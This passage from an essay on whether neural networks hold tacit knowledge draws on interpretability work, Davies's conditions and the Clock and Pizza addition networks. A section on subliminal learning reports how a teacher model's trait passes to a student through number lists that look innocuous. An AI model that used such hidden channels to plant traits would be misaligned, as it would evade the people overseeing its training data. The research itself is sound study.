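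Some researchers reject the claim of opacity. "Mysterianism" is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend this view to a mechanism that people built. Engineers know a network's structure because they designed it, and they know what it is for and which mathematical function they built it to approximate. Its behaviour may still surprise them, but so may that of a pendulum or a database. Guest and colleagues suspect that the word "understanding" is now used to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. The one gap they accept is that nobody understands the data that a network has compressed and stored.

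One answer is that people can understand a system at one level and not at another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: the task it performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A chess program's task is to win, its procedure might be to look three moves ahead and count the pieces, and its parts are circuits running code. An opponent who knows the procedure can set a trap that closes on the fourth move, and knowing about the circuits would not help her do this. Engineers who train a network know its task and its parts. They chose the examples of right answers but not the procedure for producing them, and they often don't know what that procedure is.

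Gyges, writing before Guest and colleagues, makes much the same distinction. We understand a network's mathematics, training procedure and training objective because somebody had to write them down. We mostly don't understand the result of the training. A language model is a bundle of statistics about words, just as a river is water, but we learn little about a particular model or river from either description.

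The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* bases its argument on a theoretical book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, which it claims greatly improved our understanding of how networks work. A general theory of this kind may explain why training succeeds, but it would not show what a particular network has learned about sleep apnoea.

In 2023, the computer scientist Matt Welsh claimed in Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Another writer in the magazine raised a different objection to this claim. Research on explaining networks usually begins by extracting separate features that researchers can describe in sentences. The writer complained that this avoids the question of how to understand the network itself. If the network does not work with such features, a neat list of them may give researchers the false impression that they have read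 it.

The dispute leaves little support for the argument that networks have tacit knowledge because nobody understands them. If Guest and colleagues are right, people understand networks well enough, so the premise is false. If they are wrong, the conclusion still doesn't follow, for the same reason that a remembered telephone number isn't tacit.

### The weight file

A model's weights are normally stored in a file. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and the copy will do whatever the original does on the same kind of computer. A printout with 5,000 weights to a page would run to 14 million pages of numbers, without any sentences about Paris or other subjects.

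A violin maker cannot write down her tacit knowledge and post it to a colleague. An apprentice has to spend years with her, and some never learn the skill. It would therefore be odd if a network's weights held tacit knowledge, because they are fully codified as a finite string of symbols that leaves nothing out. But people usually codify knowledge so that a reader can learn from it, and nobody learns to recognise faces by reading a weight file. Only a computer that runs the file gains the ability.

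Clerks in Bronze Age Greece kept accounts of sheep and wool on clay tablets, in a script now called Linear B. Until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, a scholar could copy every sign correctly without knowing what any tablet meant. The clerks' knowledge was still explicit, because they could read what they had written. A weight file is different because nobody has ever been able to read it. Nobody chose its notation, and there may be no key for translating it.

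Two files of weights may look completely different and still describe the same network. In the staircase lamp, units P and Q can swap places, along with their weights, and the lamp will work as before. Søgaard mentions that ten interchangeable items can be arranged in more than 3.5 million orders (10! = 3,628,800).

Codified knowledge need not be intelligible. If explicit knowledge is what its holder can put into symbols that others understand, the knowledge in a weight file is not explicit, because nobody can understand the symbols. A looser definition, close to Collins's, counts any knowledge as explicit if a string of symbols can pass it on. By that definition, a chef's feel for seasoning would become explicit once someone scanned her brain well enough to duplicate it, even though nobody, including her, could say more about seasoning than before.

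### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

When the unreadable material is in the weight file, people at least know where it is. But experiments on *subliminal learning*, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, produced training data that looks ordinary and still carries something no human reader would notice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and repeated it on models with public weights.

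Researchers tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything else. Next they train a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is, it sometimes shares the teacher's preference, although no animal appears in its training data.

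Nief and colleagues asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Before training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In the best case, the trained student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the model's standard opening instruction, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed that instruction from the test. A love of dolphins did not transfer at all, and another model family, Llama 3.1, did not show the effect.

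They blame the effect on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common shortcut in training that leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and learns only a small correction:

new weights = *W* + (α/*r*) × *B* × *A*

Here *B* and *A* are narrow grids of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 requires 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32, almost absent at rank 512, and absent when the researchers trained all the weights directly.

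Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute this explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, when they trained all its weights. They also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be for the effect to occur. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how many of the other students favoured the chosen animal more than any control did.

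| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

A close relationship is therefore not strictly necessary, but little of the preference gets through without one. Tang and colleagues also identified part of what carries the preference. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in those lists. These produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in another family, OLMo. A statistician might notice that some numbers were unusually common, but would have no reason to connect them with elephants.

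*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the connection has little to do with meaning. It reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model family and 1.3 times as strong in another. The student also picked up traces of how the researchers had given the teacher its preference. When they had created it by altering the teacher's activations, the student's activations came to imitate the alteration. This did not happen when they had used an instruction instead.

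A liking for wolves isn't true or false, so passing it on doesn't count as passing on tacit knowledge. But the experiments show how much readability depends on the reader, since the same list of numbers can be useless to a person, have almost no effect on an unrelated model, and pass the preference to a copy of the teacher. People may still be able to detect the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called "weight lens", which identified the acquired trait of nearly every student from the student's weights alone.

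### Learning what only a network knew

People have also tried to learn from networks that outperform them. Eye specialists look every day at photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but did not know that these reveal a patient's sex. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* that they had trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999. Given a random man's photograph and a random woman's from the larger group, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time, where chance is 50%.

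The researchers knew each patient's sex from medical records, but they didn't know how anyone could see it in the eye. Maps of the areas that most influenced the network pointed to parts such as the optic disc and the blood vessels, but didn't show what to look for there. The researchers' position fits the account in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), which holds that deep learning gives its users knowledge how, in Ryle's sense, but does not generally give them knowledge with a rationale, because networks are opaque.

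Later researchers looked for the cue. In 2021 Korot and colleagues found that their own network was right about 85% of the time on eyes with a healthy fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, but only about 69% of the time when the fovea was diseased, which suggested that the fovea matters. For *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues studied visualisations of a network's decisions and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine of the guesses held up on a new set of photographs, and five of those held up on another. Men's eyes had, for instance, longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and afterwards did significantly better.

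This is probably the closest anyone has come to teaching people what a network learned. But the five differences in the eyes would exist even if the network had ignored them. To show that the network uses them, someone would have to change only the vessels in a photograph, or intervene on the matching activations, and see whether the answer changed.

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, worked with a chess program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. They compared the program's activations for a line of play that it preferred, *z*⁺, with its activations for a worse line from the same position, *z*⁻. They then searched for a list of numbers *v* such that

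*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

in case after case, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Such a *v* may stand for something that the program looks for, and the researchers called it a concept. They kept only concepts that passed two checks. Training on positions that illustrated the concept had to help a weaker version of the program choose the right moves in new positions. The concept also had to be typical of AlphaZero's games and not of human ones.

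Four leading grandmasters then worked through chess puzzles built on these concepts. They first solved some without help, then studied others with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new ones. All four found more of the program's moves at the end than at the beginning. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from general practice with an unfamiliar type of puzzle.

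The grandmasters received examples without a verbal rule, like the students of rocks and plants whom Polanyi described. If the teaching worked, they learned something from a network that neither it nor its makers had put into words, and they may not have been able to put it into words either. In that case, people can learn what a network has learned without anyone having read it.

### Everything the best Go program knows

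A handful of chess concepts and five differences between eyes are a small part of what these networks have learned. In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed a much harder task in a post called *Challenge: Know Everything That the Best Go Bot Knows About Go*. Programs already played this board game far better than any person. Filan asked people to understand such a program well enough to know everything it knew about the game. He wasn't sure that this was realistic, and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years.

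It isn't obvious what the task includes. A Go program uses its weights to judge positions, but it also calculates ahead. With unlimited time, it could start from the rules, train itself for a million years and then play, so it would hardly need to know anything in advance. Most people would not say that it knew all the resulting moves from the start. A stricter approach would count only what the program can get out of its weights with little calculation. Filan asked what the program knows at particular points in time.

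It is also unclear what form the answer should take. A complete list of statements like "in this kind of position, it is a good idea to play there" might be possible, and Filan was willing to accept such statements. But writing a statement for everything an athlete does by instinct looks hopeless, and the same may be true of a Go program. The list would in effect be an expert system that plays Go as well as the network does, which programmers failed to write before networks learned the game from examples.

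Søgaard's account of summaries helps explain why. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Likewise, a description of a network has to leave out details to be short enough to follow. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network that had a million. Gyges predicts that the problem will get worse. If training ever produced a network with no waste, the only correct explanation of what it does would be as large as the network.

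A literally complete reading would then be useless, because the complete description is the weight file, which we already have. A more useful, practical standard is that someone has read what a program has learned about a type of position if she can predict its moves in new positions of that type, say what they depend on, and say which change to the weights would alter them. By this standard, people can read a program in part, and better in some areas than in others.

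### Once somebody has read it

If people get better at reading networks, whether what they read is still tacit depends on what "tacit" means. Budding, who argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, distinguishes two further senses. In the *epistemic* sense, knowledge is tacit if an observer needs special tools and much interpretation to find it, and explicit if a programmer can read it directly. In the *metaphysical* sense, knowledge is tacit only if nobody could describe its content even in principle, although the structures that hold it exist and guide what the system does. Suppose that researchers with good tools find where a network stores its rule for making verbs agree, and can describe the rule. The rule is tacit in the epistemic sense both before and after the discovery, because finding it takes special tools. It is explicit in the metaphysical sense,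 because people can describe it.

Both senses depend on observers, though to different degrees. The epistemic sense depends on how much work it takes to read the network, so a rule could become explicit because somebody published better software, without any change to the network. That is useful for an engineer to track, but it is a strange way to classify what the network knows. Budding points out that the metaphysical sense is relative as well, because what people can describe depends on the concepts they have. An internal structure may match no everyday idea and still be easy to describe in a technical vocabulary, and people can always invent new words. It would therefore be very hard to show that any structure is tacit in the metaphysical sense, because failing to describe it so far doesn't prove that it can't be described.

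If knowledge is tacit when its holder cannot state it, it stays tacit even after someone else has worked it out. Linguists have written down the rule for who "herself" refers to in an English sentence, but a speaker who has never read their work still follows the rule without being able to state it. Her knowledge is as tacit as it was before they wrote the rule down. The same goes for networks that researchers have decoded, such as a small one that does a form of clock arithmetic, because the networks still cannot state their own methods.

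One objection is that this picks the wrong knower. A hospital that uses a retinal network might treat the doctors, the engineers and the network as a single group that knows how to tell men's eyes from women's. When Delavari and colleagues wrote down what to look for, such a group could state something it could not state before. Thalmann similarly holds that the main knower is the practice around a network. On this view, reading a network can make tacit knowledge explicit, because the readers are part of the knower. But the knowledge was then never the network's alone, so the view does not support the claim that the network itself had tacit knowledge.

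A later language model might also learn to state the rule by training on the researchers' publications. But the rule it recites need not be connected to the internal state that makes its verbs agree. To find out whether it follows the rule it recites, we need a test of rule-following that does not rely on what anyone says about the rule.

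## When does a system follow a rule that it does not state?

Linguists also need a way to tell which unstated rules people follow. Chomsky held that speakers have a grammar they mostly can't state, so linguists have to infer its rules, mainly from the sentences that speakers accept and reject.

The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that several sets of rules can fit the same behaviour. For example, the phrases "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on can be made by adding each new "very" at the front or by adding it just before "good". Both rules produce the same phrases, so judgements about which phrases are English cannot be evidence for one rule over the other.

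Quine accepted that behaviour can *fit* a rule, as a falling stone fits the law of gravity. He also accepted that a rule can *guide* someone who can state it, as a recipe guides a cook. Chomsky needed a third possibility, a rule that guides a speaker who can't state it. Quine asked what could make it true that she is guided by one of two equivalent rules and not the other.

The same doubt arises about networks. Budding imagines one that sorts photographs of cats and dogs without error. It might use the shape of the ears, pointy or floppy, or the shape of the pupils, slitted or round. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would separate these two rules, because the ear rule gives the answer "dog" and the pupil rule gives "cat". But no further example could separate the two rules for "very".

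### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed looking at how speakers learn and forget, as well as what they say. He invented a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so the language has a hundred sentences. If *a* stands for John, *b* for Harry, *F* for being bald and *G* for being happy, then *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

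Suppose a language has twenty words, which combine to form a hundred sentences. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21, one for each word and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence. Now suppose Ann has memorised the hundred sentences as if from a phrasebook, while Ben has learned the words and how to combine them. Nobody could tell Ann and Ben apart by asking them what the sentences mean.

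But they would have learned differently. Suppose we teach each of them the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, which is nineteen in total because *Fa* is in both groups. Ben can then work out the other 81 by himself, while Ann has to learn them one at a time.

They would also forget differently. If Ben has a stroke and no longer knows what *a* stands for, he loses all ten sentences that contain it and keeps the other ninety. Ann can lose *Fa* and keep *Ga*. If she forgot ten sentences at random, the odds against all ten sharing a word would be about 865 billion to one. But her losses might not be random. If she learned all the sentences about John on one afternoon and forgot that afternoon's work, she would lose the same ten sentences as Ben, so a single episode proves little.

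Evans concluded that a speaker tacitly knows the theory with 21 axioms if a single state explains her understanding of all the sentences containing *a*, another does the same for *b*, and so on. Understanding all ten sentences about John isn't enough, because Ann understands them too.

This does not mean that Ben believes the axioms. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, contrasts the view that such axioms state what speakers implicitly believe with the view, which he associates with Evans, that they describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Ben believes that *Fa* means that John is bald. The axiom for *a* describes how he arrives at this belief and nine others like it, but he needn't have any belief about the axiom.

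Evans's test is harder to apply when two theories are very alike. We could drop the axiom for combining words, leaving twenty axioms, if each predicate's axiom also covered combination. For example, one axiom could make a name followed by *F* true whenever the name stands for somebody bald. The longer theory implies that a single state contributes to all hundred sentences, so one injury could in principle remove a speaker's ability to combine words but leave their understanding of each word intact. The shorter theory implies no such state. But a doctor would first have to rule out more ordinary damage to hearing or memory, which can also take away every sentence at once.

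### Davies's three conditions

Engineers don't have to wait for a network to have a stroke, because they can intervene on it. Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into conditions that apply to machines as well as people. In 1990 he asked whether *connectionist* networks, as people then called artificial neural networks, could meet them. He wanted tacit knowledge to be more than merely fitting a rule, but less than containing a written statement of it, as an expert system does. He proposed three conditions:

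- *Semantic description:* the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity:* where inputs and outputs share a pattern, one internal mechanism, a *causal common factor*, leads from all those inputs to their outputs.
- *Syntactic structure:* the inputs that share the pattern also share a property that makes them engage this mechanism.

Here, "syntactic" refers to the physical features of an input that determine what the input causes, not to grammar. The notches on a key are syntactic in this sense, because they turn the lock no matter what is behind the door.

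Budding applies the conditions to an imaginary network that completes prompts about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". We can compare it with a lookup table that stores every prompt with its answer and also makes no mistakes. Both satisfy semantic description, since "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" refer to things in the world. Semantic description also reveals a pattern, because differently worded prompts can depend on the same fact about where the tower is.

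To be causally systematic, the network needs one mechanism for all prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. Suppose it has a unit for each landmark. If an engineer redirects the Eiffel Tower unit from "Paris" to "Berlin", every answer about the tower changes, whereas changing one line of the table changes only one answer.

| Prompt | Original answer | Network after one change | Table after one change |
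|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

Syntactic structure explains how the network treats differently worded prompts alike. For example, an input unit might be active whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and always trigger the same mechanism. The prompts in the table also share the words "Eiffel Tower", but the table matches each prompt as a whole, so those words have no effect by themselves.

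Two networks can differ in the same way. The network for the staircase lamp counts the raised switches in one unit, P, and makes a correction when both are up. Another network could do the same job with two units that each respond to one switch alone:

- R = A − B, with 0 in place of any negative result
- S = B − A, with 0 in place of any negative result
- Lamp = R + S

This gives the right answer for all four settings. If we hold P at 0 in the original network, neither switch can light the lamp by itself. If we hold R at 0 in the new network, switch A can no longer light the lamp by itself, but switch B still can. In the original network, P is a common factor in the two settings where the lamp should be on, whereas the new network handles those settings separately until the final addition.

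Interventions can therefore distinguish systems that behave identically, which is a good answer to much of Quine's objection, but they don't always pick out a single rule. The mechanism that leads from the Eiffel Tower to "Paris" might represent the fact that the tower is in Paris, or only some association between the two. A prompt about the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas could help decide between these, but other descriptions of the mechanism would still fit. Budding follows Davies in not requiring the mechanism itself to have a meaning that people can describe.

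### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Davies thought the networks of his day failed the condition of syntactic structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that traditional models of the mind, unlike connectionist ones, are committed to representations built from parts, as sentences are built from words. A traditional program can use one symbol for coffee wherever coffee comes up. Many networks instead use *distributed* representations, in which many units together represent each item and each unit helps represent many items.

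The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky illustrated the difference with a cup of coffee. He described the cup by small features, such as a handle, a porcelain surface, a burnt smell and hot brown liquid touching the porcelain. Once the features of an empty cup are taken away, what remains should represent coffee, but it includes liquid touching porcelain. For a can of ground coffee, what remains includes dry brown grains touching metal. Coffee on a tree has neither the liquid nor the burnt smell.

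In Budding's verbal example, a distributed network's activations for "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" are likely to differ because the contexts differ, so there may be no pattern common to all inputs about coffee. In that case, Davies argued, different inputs may engage different processes, with no causal common factor behind them all. The network then has no tacit knowledge of a rule about coffee. He allowed that describing a network as having tacit knowledge of rules could be approximately true.

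Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objected that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables. The grouping is odd. Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) described a network that read English words aloud and could also pronounce many invented words, though not as well as people can. A lookup table of real words would have no entry for any of the invented ones.

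Schröder proposed a different understanding of causal systematicity, which he linked to the idea that one underlying structure can support several dispositions. For instance, the loose electrons in copper make it conduct both heat and electricity. This idea seems to fit a distributed network, where the same weights contribute to many different outputs. He also argued that an unstated rule might be psychologically real even if that single rule does not cause anything. Davies's approach excludes such a rule because it involves finding rules by looking for causes.

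### How near is near enough?

Budding keeps semantic description and causal systematicity but relaxes syntactic structure. Language models represent words by *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. She requires only that inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that lie near one another, rather than that they share an identical property, so that the network can recognise them as similar and process them by a shared mechanism. She cites studies in which embeddings reflect similarities between colours and between the meanings of words.

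She doesn't say how near is near enough, and looking for a distance may be a mistake. Suppose a network represents each phrase by two numbers. One of its units, the "coffee unit", subtracts 5 from the first number and replaces any negative result with 0.

| Phrase | First number | Second number | Coffee unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a coffee plantation | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| drinking coffee | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| a cup of coffee | 6 | 8 | 1 |
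| a cup of tea | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The unit responds to all the coffee phrases and not to "a cup of tea", even though "a cup of coffee" is only 2 away from "a cup of tea" and about 7.6 away from "a coffee plantation" (the square root of 3² + 7²). Its response depends on which side of a boundary a phrase falls on, and phrases on the same side can be far apart.

The example supports Budding's conclusion, because one mechanism handles every coffee phrase even though the phrases have no number in common. But it also suggests that she might not have needed to weaken Davies's condition. Having a first number above 5 is a physical property of the input in his sense, and all the coffee phrases have it. Davies could object that this property matters only because a later unit responds to it, but a key's notches also matter only because they fit a lock. The example also seems to support Schröder's complaint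 that Davies's notion of a syntactic property was too weak to show that a system has a language of thought, since a boundary between numbers is not much like a word.

Nearness alone would count too many systems as having tacit knowledge. A program could store a million phrases with their embeddings and answers, then respond to a new phrase by copying the answer to the nearest stored one. It would place similar inputs close together and usually treat them alike, but it would still be a lookup table with a better search. Changing one stored answer would affect only the phrases nearest to that entry. Budding can exclude this program because it isn't causally systematic, but then her weaker condition adds little to causal systematicity in separating systems that have tacit knowledge from those that don't.

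The embedding layer is also hard to use as an answer to Davies. In a typical language model, this first layer is a lookup table that gives a word, or a fragment of one, the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, although some models add information about its position. "Coffee" therefore starts out much the same in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share the kind of property that Davies asked for. The differences that Smolensky described appear in later layers, where the model combines the word with its neighbours.

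Some of those differences are useful. A model has to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, although both begin with the same embedding. It also has to connect "the Eiffel Tower" with "the tallest structure on the Champ de Mars", which have almost no words in common. An identical embedding can't accomplish either task, so Budding's reply has to hold for the later layers. She mentions embeddings "at various stages of processing", but grants that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. She has only indirect evidence that they follow similar ones, from experiments in which researchers edit a model's stored facts.

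Budding also warns that the mechanisms in a distributed network may not be clearly separable. The same units can take part in several processes, so changing one answer might disturb unrelated ones. If a typical network is only roughly systematic, she and Davies may disagree more about what to call tacit knowledge than about how networks work. Davies thought that the rules described the networks approximately and denied them tacit knowledge, while Budding is willing to attribute it on imperfect evidence.

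### One mechanism for each fact

Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern, so whether a system counts as systematic depends on which pattern we choose. Budding's imaginary network is systematic relative to different wordings of one fact, because a single mechanism handles all its output about where the Eiffel Tower is. But it could have a separate mechanism for every landmark. It would then be more like Ann than Ben, with a list of facts where she has a list of sentences.

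Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* (2025), an interview with Budding in her university's magazine, describes a more demanding test. An engineer adjusts a model so that it places Paris in Italy, then asks about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. If the model puts them in Italy too, it has carried the change from one fact to others. Similarly, if Ben found out that *a* stood for Jack, he would change his mind about the meaning of all ten sentences.

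Budding's dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), adds criteria for the interventions themselves, taken from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On his account, changing a mechanism shows that it causes an output only if the change affects the output through that mechanism and not by some other route. Suppose an engineer alters the Eiffel Tower unit but accidentally also makes the network more inclined to answer "Berlin" to everything. She could then learn nothing about the unit from the network's new answers about the tower. Budding applied these criteria to two published methods of intervening on language models and found convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

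### Explanations as claims about hidden rules

If networks can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, we can treat some explanations of their behaviour as claims about that knowledge, as Nardi Lam proposed in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (2022). In Budding's summary of the proposal, research on explaining artificial intelligence should aim to identify and describe a system's tacit knowledge.

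The proposal requires more of an explanation than accurate predictions. Budding describes a network that seemed to recognise horses well, until researchers found that it relied on a watermark present in every horse photograph it had trained on. Someone might explain its answers with the rule "if there is a watermark, answer 'horse'". The rule summarises the network's behaviour if it matches the network's answers, but it describes tacit knowledge only if some mechanism inside the network also leads from watermarks to "horse". An engineer who hopes to repair the network by removing that mechanism can do so only if it exists.

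Budding points out that Lam did not show that networks have such knowledge. In *Do large language models have conceptual knowledge?*, an earlier outline of her project, Budding drew on both Lam and Davies and hoped to show that tacit knowledge could explain language models' behaviour "to some extent". But she noted that causal systematicity did not directly apply to current models, because their representations are distributed. She later proposed a weaker version of syntactic structure to remove that obstacle.

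### A causal structure that may not be knowledge

Davies's account, even with Budding's changes, describes a causal structure and leaves open whether anything with that structure *knows* the rule. In the Cursor interview, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

A vending machine seems to satisfy all three conditions, but few people would say that it knows what a euro is worth. A one-euro coin stands for a certain value, and so does the credit on the machine's display. All one-euro coins have the same size and weight, so they trigger a single mechanism that adds a euro to the credit.

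Davies did not spell out semantic description in detail, so we could exclude the machine by requiring that inputs and outputs mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who use it. But then language models might fail too. Budding counts their inputs and outputs as meaningful because the words conventionally refer to things, and the value of a coin is also conventional.

*Meaning is use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the much bolder claim that the same conditions "define genuine, unarticulated understanding", and argues that language models have such understanding. But the conditions don't mention understanding or belief, and Budding's argument doesn't need either.

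Evans's example suggests a more modest use of the account. Ben knows what *Fa* means, and the axioms describe how he works it out, but he doesn't have to know the axioms. Similarly, if a language model has a causal common factor for prompts about the Eiffel Tower, that factor explains how the model reaches the answer "Paris". Whether the answer expresses knowledge depends on what else knowledge requires, such as belief, reliability or reasons. A vending machine and a language model could differ greatly in those respects even if both satisfied Davies's conditions.

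## Do trained networks contain such rules?

The clearest evidence comes from small networks that add on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do such sums on an imaginary clock with 113 hours. The network was a tiny, single-layer *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all the others right. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy *grokking*.

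The network could answer sums that weren't in its training data, so it had learned more than a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues worked out its procedure, which treats numbers as angles, from its weights and activations.

### Adding angles

The procedure has three steps, where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *w* is the angle that stands for one hour:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* becomes the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), and *b* becomes cos(*wb*), sin(*wb*).
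2. Combine the two points to get the angle of the sum:
   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   - sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give every possible answer *c* a score, and choose the highest:
   - score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

On an ordinary clock, each hour spans 30°. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, so the points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). Step 2 gives a cosine of (0.5 × 0) − (−0.866 × 1) = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30°, or one o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 scores (0.866 × 0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1, the highest possible score.

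The answer 2 scores 0.866, which is close to the correct answer's 1, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbouring answer would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, each with a different value of *w*. Suppose we add a second circle on which each hour is worth 150°. The answer 1 scores 1 again, for a total of 2, but the answer 2 now scores −0.866, for a total of 0. No wrong answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, on which an hour is worth 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360°/113. They call these multiples the key frequencies.

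Finding such waves in the activations shows only that the information is there, so they also altered the network's activations and outputs and measured the effect on its *loss*, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the right answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five cut it by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with values calculated from trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy. When they removed the ten patterns of activation that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

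This is close to what Davies asked for. Each frequency contributes to every sum, so deleting one frequency disturbs all the sums, unlike deleting a line from a lookup table. The number 10 also becomes the same point on a given circle whichever number it is added to, which gives the inputs the shared property he required. The network has five such mechanisms where Davies speaks of one, but they all work the same way on the same sums.

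### The clock and the pizza

Another network can reach the same answers with a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do addition on a clock with 59 hours. They varied one component, *attention*, which lets a transformer adjust how much each word or number in the input affects its processing of the others. With ordinary attention, their network seemed to use the procedure above, which they named the Clock. When they held attention constant, the network used a procedure they named the Pizza.

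The Pizza procedure also begins by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock, the halfway point is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15° from the centre. For 7 + 6, it is (−0.933, −0.25), at 195°. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is one o'clock, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same direction after a full turn. The halfway points for all sums that come to 1 lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the halfway point.

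This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point for 9 + 3 is the centre itself, and so is the one for 10 + 4, although the answers differ. Even when the numbers are not quite opposite, the halfway point is close to the centre and the network has little to go on. Its score for an answer therefore contains an extra factor:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

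The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are exactly opposite on a circle. Using several circles compensates for the low values, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

Both networks got all 3,481 possible sums right. But when Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When limited to one circle, that network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between *a* and *b*. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

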